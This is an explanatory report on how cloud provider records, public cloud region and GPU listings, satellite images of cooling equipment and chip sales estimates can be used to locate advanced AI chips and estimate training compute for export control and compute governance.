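# Cloud provider data for verifying the location and use of advanced AI chips

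## What do cloud providers record about AI chips, and why do governments want it?

Cloud providers are companies that run data centers and rent out the computers inside them over the internet. Many of these computers contain AI chips, which are processors built to train or run AI models, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). To run this business, a provider needs to know how many chips it has, which building each one is in, who has rented it and for how long. Governments want this information too. Advanced AI chips are those powerful enough to fall under United States export controls, and US officials need to find out whether any have reached a place or user that the rules forbid. The European Union attaches legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, so it needs a way to check how much was used.

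### From the chip to the cloud region

Larkspur Cloud, an invented provider, keeps its AI chips in nodes, which are single computers that each hold eight chips. Fast network links join 500 nodes, with 4,000 chips in total, into a cluster, a group of computers that can share one job. The cluster fills two halls of a data center, the building that supplies power, cooling and security. The other halls hold ordinary servers with no AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulators, defines node, cluster and data center in much the same way. The cluster is the unit to monitor for large-scale training, because nodes must exchange data to work on the same training run.

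Larkspur's customers see none of this. They choose from a list of cloud regions and availability zones. A cloud region is a geographic area where the provider sells its services. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, each region contains one or more availability zones, and each zone may include one or more data centers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, puts at least three physically separate zones in every region. Larkspur has a region called North, and its zone North-A consists of two buildings on opposite sides of a city. A customer who rents a chip in North-A learns roughly where it is, but not which building it is in.

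### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Larkspur is a neocloud, a smaller provider that specializes in renting out AI chips, as the real company CoreWeave does. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud providers, such as AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and they own far more of the world's AI chips than neoclouds do. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a lower share of about two-thirds. Unlike the other four companies, Meta has mostly used its computing power itself rather than renting it out.

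Some AI developers also own clusters, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives one of them, xAI, its own entry. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on hyperscalers, so a list of chip owners is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI has built a separate dataset on users, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use. Neither dataset covers everyone. A significant minority of the world's AI computing power belongs to owners that Epoch AI groups under "Other", and a regulator looking for unaccounted-for chips would most want to know more about these owners.

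### Published, private and chip-reported data

Larkspur's website lists a GPU model for rent in North-A and gives its hourly price. Anyone can gather such listings with a simple program, as the OECD does for its census of cloud regions. The listings show that a model is available to rent in a zone, but the OECD cautions that they do not show how many GPUs the provider has there. The entry for North-A would look the same if Larkspur had eight chips there instead of 4,000.

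The company's private files include an asset register with each chip's serial number, rack and street address, contracts that name the customers, and bills that record what they used. Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers to list the customer and usage data that such firms generally have, noting how easily a customer could distort each kind.

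| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | By altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node measurements | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | By altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
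| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | Typically not | |

A provider can hardly be wrong about how many chips it has billed for, because its revenue depends on the count. The customer's identity matters more for export control, but the name on the account is among the easier things to fake. The last row is empty because customers pay for confidentiality, and providers usually cannot inspect their code or data.

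Data also comes from the chips themselves. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which runs a small program, or agent, on each node. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the agent sends a description of the machine, including a unique identifier, and then a regular stream of readings. It also supports attestation, which proves a chip's identity with a cryptographically signed statement that is much harder to forge than a spreadsheet entry. To produce this statement, the agent gathers evidence about the GPU and signs it with certificates held on the device.

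Two features limit the service's usefulness to a regulator. It is opt-in and the customer installs the agent, so an operator with something to hide can leave it out. The dashboard also sorts machines into "compute zones", but the operator assigns these, and they don't verify location. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, every machine starts as "Unassigned" until the operator puts it in a group. If Larkspur assigned a node to North-A and then shipped it abroad, the label alone would not reveal the move.

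### Where is the chip, who is using it, and what is it computing?

A single policy can require answers to all of these questions. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and the next administration revoked, required the owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second to report the clusters' existence and location. It also sought to make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would require measuring customers' use.

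Suppose an inspector visits Larkspur's building and matches the serial numbers of all 4,000 chips to their export papers. This confirms that the chips are where they should be, but the inspector still doesn't know who is using them, because the customer may be on another continent and work entirely by remote access (over a network). Public region lists are even less useful for identifying users, because they only describe what is on offer.

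Suppose Larkspur has run thorough know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which aim to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. The renter is a firm called Dunmore Analytics, and Larkspur knows who owns it. Dunmore has declared that it will model the weather. The declaration may be false, and nothing in Dunmore's ownership papers would reveal that. The papers also don't prove that the chips are still in North-A. Larkspur might have sold half of them last month and be serving Dunmore from another site.

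Measurements from the cluster can help show what Dunmore is computing. Large training runs tend to keep many chips steadily busy, produce regular traffic between nodes and exchange little data with the outside internet. Software can learn to recognize these signs, and on a research dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, one classifier distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would hold on commercial clusters, where hardware and software vary more and customers may disguise their work. They point out that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator. A power reading also doesn't identify who ran the job, so the same trace could come from Dunmore, a university or Larkspur's own engineers.

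*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development, distinguishes failure to locate chips from failure to verify their use. A government may lose track of the chips, or it may gather every large cluster into known data centers but be unable to trust the instruments meant to show what the clusters are doing.

### Estimating training compute

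"Compute" is short for computing power, and training compute is the total number of operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Whoever knows the hardware can estimate the total with one formula:

**C = N × H × U × L**

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips used in the run, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, from the manufacturer's data sheet. This peak depends on the precision of the numbers the chip processes. For NVIDIA's H100, it is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about double that with 8-bit numbers. U is the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European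 Commission's research service, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. L is the length of the run in seconds. For the most advanced models at that time, runs lasted two to four months.

The European Commission (2025) includes the same formula in its guidelines for developers who must work out whether a model crosses a legal threshold. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer judges accurate to within 30%.

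Larkspur could get N and L from its billing system, and could work out H from the chip model on the bill. It would need node measurements for U. Outsiders without those measurements have to assume a value, and the usual range for U alone makes the answer uncertain by a factor of three. Even with an exact U, the formula gives only the total compute available to Dunmore during the rental, which is an upper limit on the compute used for any one training run. Dunmore may have spent it on one large run, on several small ones or on answering queries with a finished model.

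A second method estimates training compute without hardware data. For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most. But the second method requires knowing the model's design and the size of its training data, which developers tend to treat as trade secrets. A cloud provider can apply the hardware formula without inspecting the customer's job, which is partly why Erben and colleagues recommend it to regulators.

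### Chips as a lever, and the doubt about falling training costs

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI through the hardware it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for it by comparing chips with the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. A chip is a physical object, and while one user is using it, another cannot. Regulators can count chips and look up their speed. A cluster of thousands of chips draws so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only ASML supplies.

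The main doubt about C is how well it measures what governments worry about, which is what a model can do. C counts operations, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer of them. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would therefore take 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end of that range, or in about seven months at the high end. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a developer with a constant budget of $1,000 eventually comes close to the leaders, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware help every developer while the extra spending of the richest brings diminishing returns. The paper measures closeness by training loss, a model's prediction error in training, and a small gap in loss could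 still correspond to a large gap in useful ability.

There are also ways around the count, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several: letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers, training a small model with the help of a larger one, and adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. It quotes the researcher Hooker, who considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

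Defenders of compute controls accept much of this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so limits on chips may slow the progress that makes those limits less effective. Erben and colleagues concede that a FLOP figure can't mark a fixed level of danger. They would use thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day for closer scrutiny, and revise the figure as the field moves. Cloud providers' records are better suited to this more modest purpose, because the largest runs need the largest clusters.

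Cloud providers' records are less useful for finding hidden chips. According to Barnett, the vast majority of AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, but whether someone could carry out a secret training run depends on the absolute number of chips outside them, and every gain in efficiency lowers the number needed.

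## What do public lists of cloud regions and GPU models show?

The first attempt to map the world's rentable AI chips relied mainly on lists that cloud providers publish for their customers. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) studied which countries have such chips on their territory, because a government can most easily enforce its rules on equipment inside its own borders. They had no access to private inventories, so in October 2023 they used the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers to record what each one offered in each place. The OECD has since turned their method into a regular measure, and the three researchers have repeated the census with more providers.

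### How the 2023 census worked

The researchers chose three American providers (AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud). These six made up the great majority of the public cloud market, worldwide and in each part of the world. Public cloud services are those that any customer can rent.

They then listed all 187 cloud regions that the six providers offered. Providers usually name a region after a nearby city, so the researchers looked up the cities in a database to find each region's approximate location. The regions were in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China as the providers do.

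For each region, the researchers checked which of five NVIDIA models a customer could rent. Three were successive NVIDIA flagships: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100 from 2023. NVIDIA introduced the other two, the A800 and H800, to keep selling to China under US export limits, and the US soon extended the limits to cover them. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the census left out chips cloud companies design themselves, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

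Finally, the researchers sorted countries by the best GPU available there. They counted a country as able to host training if at least one of its cloud regions had an A100 or H100. If a country's best GPU was the V100, they considered it suited to deployment, which means running a finished AI model for its users.

| Class | Best GPU listed | Countries in October 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
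| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, Japan, India |
| Compute South | V100 | 13 | Brazil, Malaysia, Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Norway, Philippines, United Arab Emirates |

The class names echo the division between a rich Global North and a poorer Global South, and the classes match that division closely. China and India are the only Global South countries in the top class, and Switzerland is the only Global North country in the middle one. Nine countries in the Compute Desert had cloud regions, but none of those regions offered any of the five GPUs.

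Of the 187 regions, 101 offered at least one of the five models. China had 27 of these and the United States had 22, together almost half. However, the United States had more regions with the newer models. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The A100 was available in 18 American regions and nine Chinese ones, and most of China's listings were for the older V100.

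The OECD treats this census as a pilot study. According to its report *The geography of AI compute*, 101 of the 187 regions were in OECD member countries, but the census's country table shows that only 52 of those offered GPUs. The number of regions worldwide that offered GPUs was also 101, by coincidence. Thirteen OECD countries could host training, four more were suited to deployment only, and the rest had no public cloud AI chips. These figures are now out of date. The H100 was NVIDIA's best chip at the time of the census, and cloud providers have since added newer models such as the B200 and B300.

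### What ten experts added

Lehdonvirta and his co-authors also interviewed five researchers, three informants from hyperscalers and two from policy to check the method and fill gaps in the lists, above all the number of chips. None of the ten could or would give a figure. Hyperscalers treat the number of GPUs in each region as highly confidential, and one informant said only that regions are "definitely not identical in this respect".

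The informants generally agreed that an American region probably has more chips of a given model than a region elsewhere that lists the same model. The researchers concluded that counting chips would probably make the differences between countries look larger. This is plausible, but it rests on the judgment of a few people the researchers found through their professional networks, and nobody checked it against an inventory.

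The interviews also suggested that commercial choices shaped the map alongside export controls. Export controls explain the missing H100s in China, but not why most other countries also had older chips. New GPUs may reach American data centers first. Providers also have reason to concentrate training chips in a few large sites, since developers can send a training job abroad with little loss of performance. Chips used for deployment need to be closer to users, because a voice assistant feels slow if the server is too far away. This would explain why V100s were spread more evenly. Some European customers also needed training chips in Europe because their data could not leave the region.

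The census supports the claim that the six providers were not openly renting out H100, H800 or A800 GPUs in China. The researchers also took this as a sign that US restrictions appeared to have worked, but a comment from one informant weakens that conclusion. The informant said that any restricted GPUs reaching China were probably going into private clusters, because a public cloud that openly broke the rules could lose access to the NVIDIA chips it was still allowed to buy. If smuggled chips stay out of public clouds, the lists would look the same whether China had many of them or none.

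### From a one-off census to an OECD measure

*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written with OECD staff, adapted the method for regular use. It covered nine providers that together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. People still collected the data by hand from websites and customer interfaces, but the OECD planned to automate this.

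The OECD now collects this data through the providers' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Its program requests each provider's regions and availability zones, then the instances offered in each zone. An instance is a computer for rent with a set amount of memory and a set type of processor and, in some cases, GPU. The program has no privileged access, although some providers require an account or an access key. The OECD repeats the collection on a regular schedule.

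The automated version is more detailed than the pilot in two ways. It counts zones instead of whole regions, and it recognizes many more chips, including AMD's and Intel's as well as those that Google, AWS and Tencent design for themselves. The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers:

- Tier 1 chips can train models, fine-tune them (adapt an existing model with further training) and run them.
- Tier 2 chips can fine-tune models and run them.
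- Tier 3 chips can only run models.
- Tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI work.

Each zone takes the tier of its best chip, and zones with no GPU form a fifth group.

The automated measure covers seven providers: AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the European company Exoscale. Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave have yet to be added, although the 2023 census included Huawei. Anyone comparing the two datasets could therefore mistake Huawei's absence for a fall in the number of Chinese regions.

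The OECD presents its country results on an interactive data page. One of its main indicators is the share of a country's zones in each tier, which can be misleading because it ignores how many zones the country has. In the 2023 census, Israel's only region offered the A100, as did 18 of the 27 regions in the United States. Applying the OECD's calculation to those regions gives Israel 100% for the A100 and the United States 67%. A count of zones avoids this problem but still leaves out their size.

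The OECD designed these indicators to help governments compare their national infrastructure and find gaps in it. It also planned to use the data in a wider index of national AI capabilities, which the OECD (2026) published in February. For these purposes, it's useful to know whether a company or university can rent a training chip in its own country, but export control officials need to know how many chips there are and who holds them.

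### Who owns the clouds and who makes the chips

The Oxford team's most recent worldwide totals come from its second census, reported in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025). The census covered the original six providers and added three European ones, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the main results, which describe the end of 2024.

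| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries able to host training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries suited to deployment only | 13 | 9 |
| Regions with AI chips in the US | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips in the EU | 11 | 27 |

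Some of the change is due to the method. The European Union's total rose by 16, and the three new providers can explain only part of that, because European firms ran six of the 132 regions with AI chips. The second census also included chips from makers other than NVIDIA, which would have added regions that the first did not count. The rest may be real growth. China's fall from 27 to 22 is just as hard to interpret, because providers may have retired old GPUs or the researchers may have stopped counting some older models.

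*AI Compute Sovereignty* divides the question of who controls AI chips into three levels, which can have very different answers: the country where the chips are, the nationality of the company that owns the data center, and the nationality of the company that supplied the chips. A 2025 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports that US companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. US companies ran 63 regions outside the United States, about 60% of all the regions there. Chinese companies ran 19 outside China, and all but three of these used NVIDIA chips. The article, which covers the same research, gives the number of countries with AI chips as 32 instead of 33.

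Ownership matters for locating chips because a government can demand records from a company based in its territory even if the company's data center is abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call this a "jurisdictional hook". They searched news articles, government announcements and industry reports for data center projects outside the United States and found 775 in 123 countries, some of them still only planned. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment, so a simple count can mislead when some sites are much larger than others.

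Investment is only a rough guide to computing power, since land, labor and equipment cost more in some countries than in others. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects in the dataset, and they warn that public information on projects in China is especially poor. A cloud region list covers far fewer companies, but it always names the provider, so it is a better starting point for finding out whom to ask.

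### One hundred chips or fifty thousand

Suppose two cloud regions, East and West, both offer NVIDIA's H100, but East has 100 of the chips and West has 50,000. As with Larkspur's listing for North-A, the public entries would not show this difference. The OECD would place both regions' zones in Tier 1, and under the 2023 method either region alone would put its country in the Compute North.

The formula for training compute shows how much this leaves out. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers at 40% of its peak speed, the middle of the usual range, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. With all 50,000 chips on one job, West would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110, while East would take about 79 years.

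An observer with only the public entry can't tell which of these regions to worry about. Satellite images and power data can help estimate the size of a site, but only if the observer already knows which buildings to look at.

### Where the chips are, and whether anyone can rent them

A cloud region covers too wide an area to identify a building. The Oxford Internet Institute once listed the places where Amazon offered its P4d instances, a type of computer with GPUs for AI work. The list named three US states (Virginia, Ohio and Oregon) and four cities (Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Dublin). An availability zone, which is a part of a region, can also cover several buildings. An inspector would need a street address, as would anyone checking a chip's distance from landmark servers, the trusted computers that time the chip's replies.

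A listed GPU may also be unavailable in practice. The interviews for the 2023 census suggested that some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them at once, or that a customer can train only a small model in a reasonable time. A researcher who sees the A100 listed in such a region might conclude that local developers have enough computing power, when most would have to run their work abroad.

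### What a GPU model reveals about its use

A chip's model name indicates what the chip can do, but not how customers use it. A customer can rent H100s, which are well suited to training, and use them only to answer queries. Many weaker chips can also do some of the work of fewer strong ones. The 2023 census suggested that Chinese regions might have extra V100s for this reason, but its classification did not account for this because it depended only on the best model listed.

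The boundaries between the classes are also partly a matter of judgment. The V100 is a deployment chip in the 2023 census, but the OECD places it in Tier 2, which includes fine-tuning. Google's TPU v3 appears in both Tier 1 and Tier 2 of the OECD's published table, so it's unclear how to classify a zone whose best chip is a TPU v3. Tier 1 ranges from the 2020 A100 to the much newer B300, so a zone that replaced all its A100s with B300s would gain a great deal of computing power but stay in the same tier.

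### Chips outside the public clouds

A census of public clouds can miss large supercomputers, as it did in Finland. In October 2023 Finland had one cloud region, which offered none of the five GPUs, so the census placed the country in the Compute Desert. Yet LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs, is in the Finnish town of Kajaani. The census missed LUMI because it belongs to a group of European governments, not a cloud provider. Its GPUs were also not among the five that the census covered.

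Chips owned by private companies are an even larger gap in these lists. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed in early 2024 that the company was investing in 340,000 of NVIDIA's H100s and A100s. Meta bought them for its own use, so they would not appear in any list of chips for rent. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave do rent out their chips, but neither Oxford census included CoreWeave, and the OECD has not yet added it.

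Commercial directories cover more of these smaller providers, but their counts differ so widely that they are useful only as leads. *1,009 GPU cloud providers, when most public lists track 63* (Higashi, 2026) describes viabandwidth, a directory that accepted any provider whose own website advertised GPU computing. The figure of 63 came from a price comparison site, getdeploying.com. A month later, viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026) reported only 588 operators. By then the directory had begun to describe its listings as checked against network evidence, and a stricter test may explain the drop from 1,009.

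Even the lower figure includes 76 resellers and 32 marketplaces, which sell access to other companies' chips, so the same GPU can appear under several names. The directory describes 375 of the operators as running their own infrastructure and confirms that 157 of these also run their own networks, but it doesn't count chips. Its geographic data is also weak, because only 170 of the original 1,009 providers published a list of the countries they served. A regulator could use such a directory to find an unfamiliar company in a particular country and then check whether it has any hardware, but should not treat the total as a measure of the market.

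### When the lists change

Providers often change what they offer, so the OECD warns against comparing different versions of its data. In October 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s. By the end of 2024, Brazil was the only South American country in the census with public cloud AI chips. This does not necessarily mean that anyone moved the V100s across a border. Providers may have withdrawn them from service, or the researchers may no longer have considered them relevant to AI.

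Conversely, a model can be new to the list even though the chips have been in the same building for years. The 2023 census didn't find the A800 in any region, but the OECD has since found it through the providers' APIs. A provider may have started to rent out A800s that it already owned, as companies sometimes build a cluster for their own use and open it to customers once their own demand has fallen. The A800s may also belong to Baidu, which the OECD covers but the 2023 census did not.

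### What the lists are still good for

Public lists work well for comparing what customers can rent in different countries. They are easy to collect, anyone can check them, and the same method applies everywhere. According to the lists, a customer of the six providers could rent an H100 in the Netherlands but not in Germany in October 2023. This doesn't establish that the Netherlands had more computing power than Germany.

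Public lists can also show that a provider offers a GPU model in a country where export rules should have prevented its arrival. A program could compare each new set of listings with a table of restricted chips and countries and flag any match for an official to examine. A match may be innocent. In 2023, nine regions in mainland China offered the A100, which US rules barred from export there, but Chinese providers had imported some of these chips before the controls took effect. An official would need the purchase dates to distinguish the lawful chips from any that arrived later. Finding no matches would be little reassurance, because a provider that broke the rules would have good reason to leave the chips off its public list.

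The lists may be most useful for deciding where to ask further questions. For example, Chinese companies used NVIDIA chips in 16 regions outside China at the end of 2024. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, because Chinese firms could buy NVIDIA chips before the US restrictions. But an official who knows the provider, the approximate place and the type of chip can ask how many chips there are, when the company bought them and which building they are in.

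Some governments may get part of this information directly. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors note that Norway has required data center operators to register with the government and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Such a register could include private clusters that no cloud provider advertises, if their operators report them.

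## How much of frontier-scale training can public data track?

A list of cloud regions shows which chip models are for rent but not how many there are. A large cluster leaves other traces that are harder to hide. The site needs permits, electricity and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and the companies that sell the chips report their revenue to investors. Researchers combine these traces to estimate how many chips a site holds, and the best public map now covers a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity. Tracking the training itself is much harder. In March 2025, researchers could find official confirmation of the cluster for only about a third of the largest known training runs.

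### Clusters that their owners announce

Many owners describe their clusters publicly to attract customers or investors. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled such announcements into a dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in 12-day windows from January 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, leaving about 2,500 possible clusters for people to check. They also used company announcements, records of AI models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers to which owners submit their own results. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

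A cluster qualified if its AI chips were on one campus and, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading cluster. After removing planned systems, probable duplicates and doubtful entries, the researchers analyzed 470 clusters. In March 2025, the largest was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset captured 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in clusters of this kind. They compared their chip counts with published estimates of chip production and of large companies' purchases. The share varied greatly by owner. The dataset included 43% of the 350,000 H100s that Meta claimed to have, about 5% of Google's H100s and none of Apple's. It also included less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that NVIDIA designed for sale in China.

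The gaps in public data tend to be where owners have little reason to disclose their clusters. A hyperscaler may publicize its biggest cluster but gains nothing from describing the smaller ones, and it may not want competitors to know its total. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022, presumably to avoid US sanctions. Even so, the researchers appear to have found 10% to 20% of China's capacity, about the same share as elsewhere. They withheld their method for finding Chinese clusters because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had since lost the information or begun to carry malware.

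Owners reported power figures for only 15% of the clusters. For the others, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by the maximum power of each chip, roughly doubled the result to allow for the rest of the computing equipment, and added a smaller allowance for cooling and power losses. These estimates agreed well with the owners' figures where both existed. Cost estimates were rougher, and the researchers expected 90% of them to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

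This coverage makes the dataset better for tracking trends than for taking an inventory. It gives good evidence that the performance of leading clusters grew about 2.5-fold each year between 2019 and 2025. But adding a single large cluster could noticeably change a country's share of the total.

### Measuring a site from its cooling equipment

Epoch AI's map can include sites whose owners have said little about them. Epoch AI's researchers usually hear of a site from the news, social media or a company statement, then look for it in satellite images. The map's *Methodology* gives an example from Madison County, Mississippi, where the New York Times had reported that Amazon was building data centers. The researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found several large buildings there and recognized them by their similarity to an Amazon site in Indiana.

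From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. An AI data center usually differs in having large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units also make it possible to measure the site. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the chips can draw:

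**IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of one unit from the type of cooling and features such as the number and size of the fans, which it has compared with the specifications of hundreds of products. On one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit stated how much water the towers could handle, and this converts to almost exactly the same figure.

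The result depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover AWS's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of AWS's Trainium chips.

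Permits help fill such gaps. Backup generators normally run on diesel and pollute the air, so a data center in the United States usually needs an air quality permit that lists the number of generators and the power of each. Local governments often publish these permits online. Some data center operators also disclose power or chip figures, and grid operators may announce large new customers. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

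Any one kind of record can miss a site. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, the company formerly known as xAI. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, the site had no utility power in 2026, so grid records would have contained little about it. Its gas turbines are across the state border in Mississippi, so a search of only Tennessee's permits would miss them. But satellite images show the cooling equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 in September. Both concluded that these could support about 200 MW.

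Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 100 MW, the true figure should be between about 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five. Estimating the number of chips requires another assumption. The researchers usually don't know which chip models a site contains, so they infer this from what the owner was buying about three months before the equipment came online.

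These estimates change as evidence arrives. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 the researchers cut their estimate of the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one NVIDIA H100. They also lowered their estimate of the site's power from 184 to 170 MW and added another Huawei chip to the estimated mix.

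Epoch AI's map of frontier data centers has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15% of the computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the map included 86 sites and 44% of global capacity. The estimate for early December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate.

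Most of the missing capacity was either left out on purpose or is at small sites that attract little attention. The map focuses on data centers that opened in 2024 or later and will need at least about 100 MW when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Outsiders can also check only part of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

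### Counting chips from revenue

Sales figures provide a world total but no locations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the largest designers, including NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, have delivered. For NVIDIA, the researchers divide the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using executives' comments to investors, and then divide each amount by an estimated price.

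Estimates of how many chips NVIDIA has sold depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data estimates that NVIDIA earned about $126 billion from the H100 and its successor, the H200, outside China. That would be 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or about five million at $25,000. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the total up to October 2025 at four million, while Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million. For NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, Huang's figure was three million and Epoch AI's estimate was 2.54 million, about 15% less.

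Estimates for other companies are less certain. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys, so the researchers start with the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimate a price from production costs. They have the least confidence in their figures for Amazon's Trainium. Most of the 90% intervals in the sales data span a factor of about two. Coding errors can also affect the estimates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports one that made NVIDIA prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended, so the number of chips was underestimated.

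Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. If the map covers slightly less than half of this, more than ten million are in places it doesn't show. Many are probably in smaller or older data centers, and others may not be installed yet, because the sales data counts chips on delivery. Diverted chips would also be in this remainder, but the sales data can't separate them from the rest because it doesn't record where chips go after they are sold.

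### From 946 megawatts to a training run

In September 2026, Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. To estimate how much training the site could do in 90 days, an outsider first needs the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes the filing that SpaceX, the site's parent company, made before selling shares to the public. The filing describes one cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of computing power, and another of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW. Dividing power by processors gives 1.91 and 2.0 kilowatts (kW) for a chip and its share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which raises these figures to 2.18 and 2.28 kW. With a rounded value of 2.2 kW, the site has:

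946,000 kW ÷ 2.2 kW = 430,000 chips

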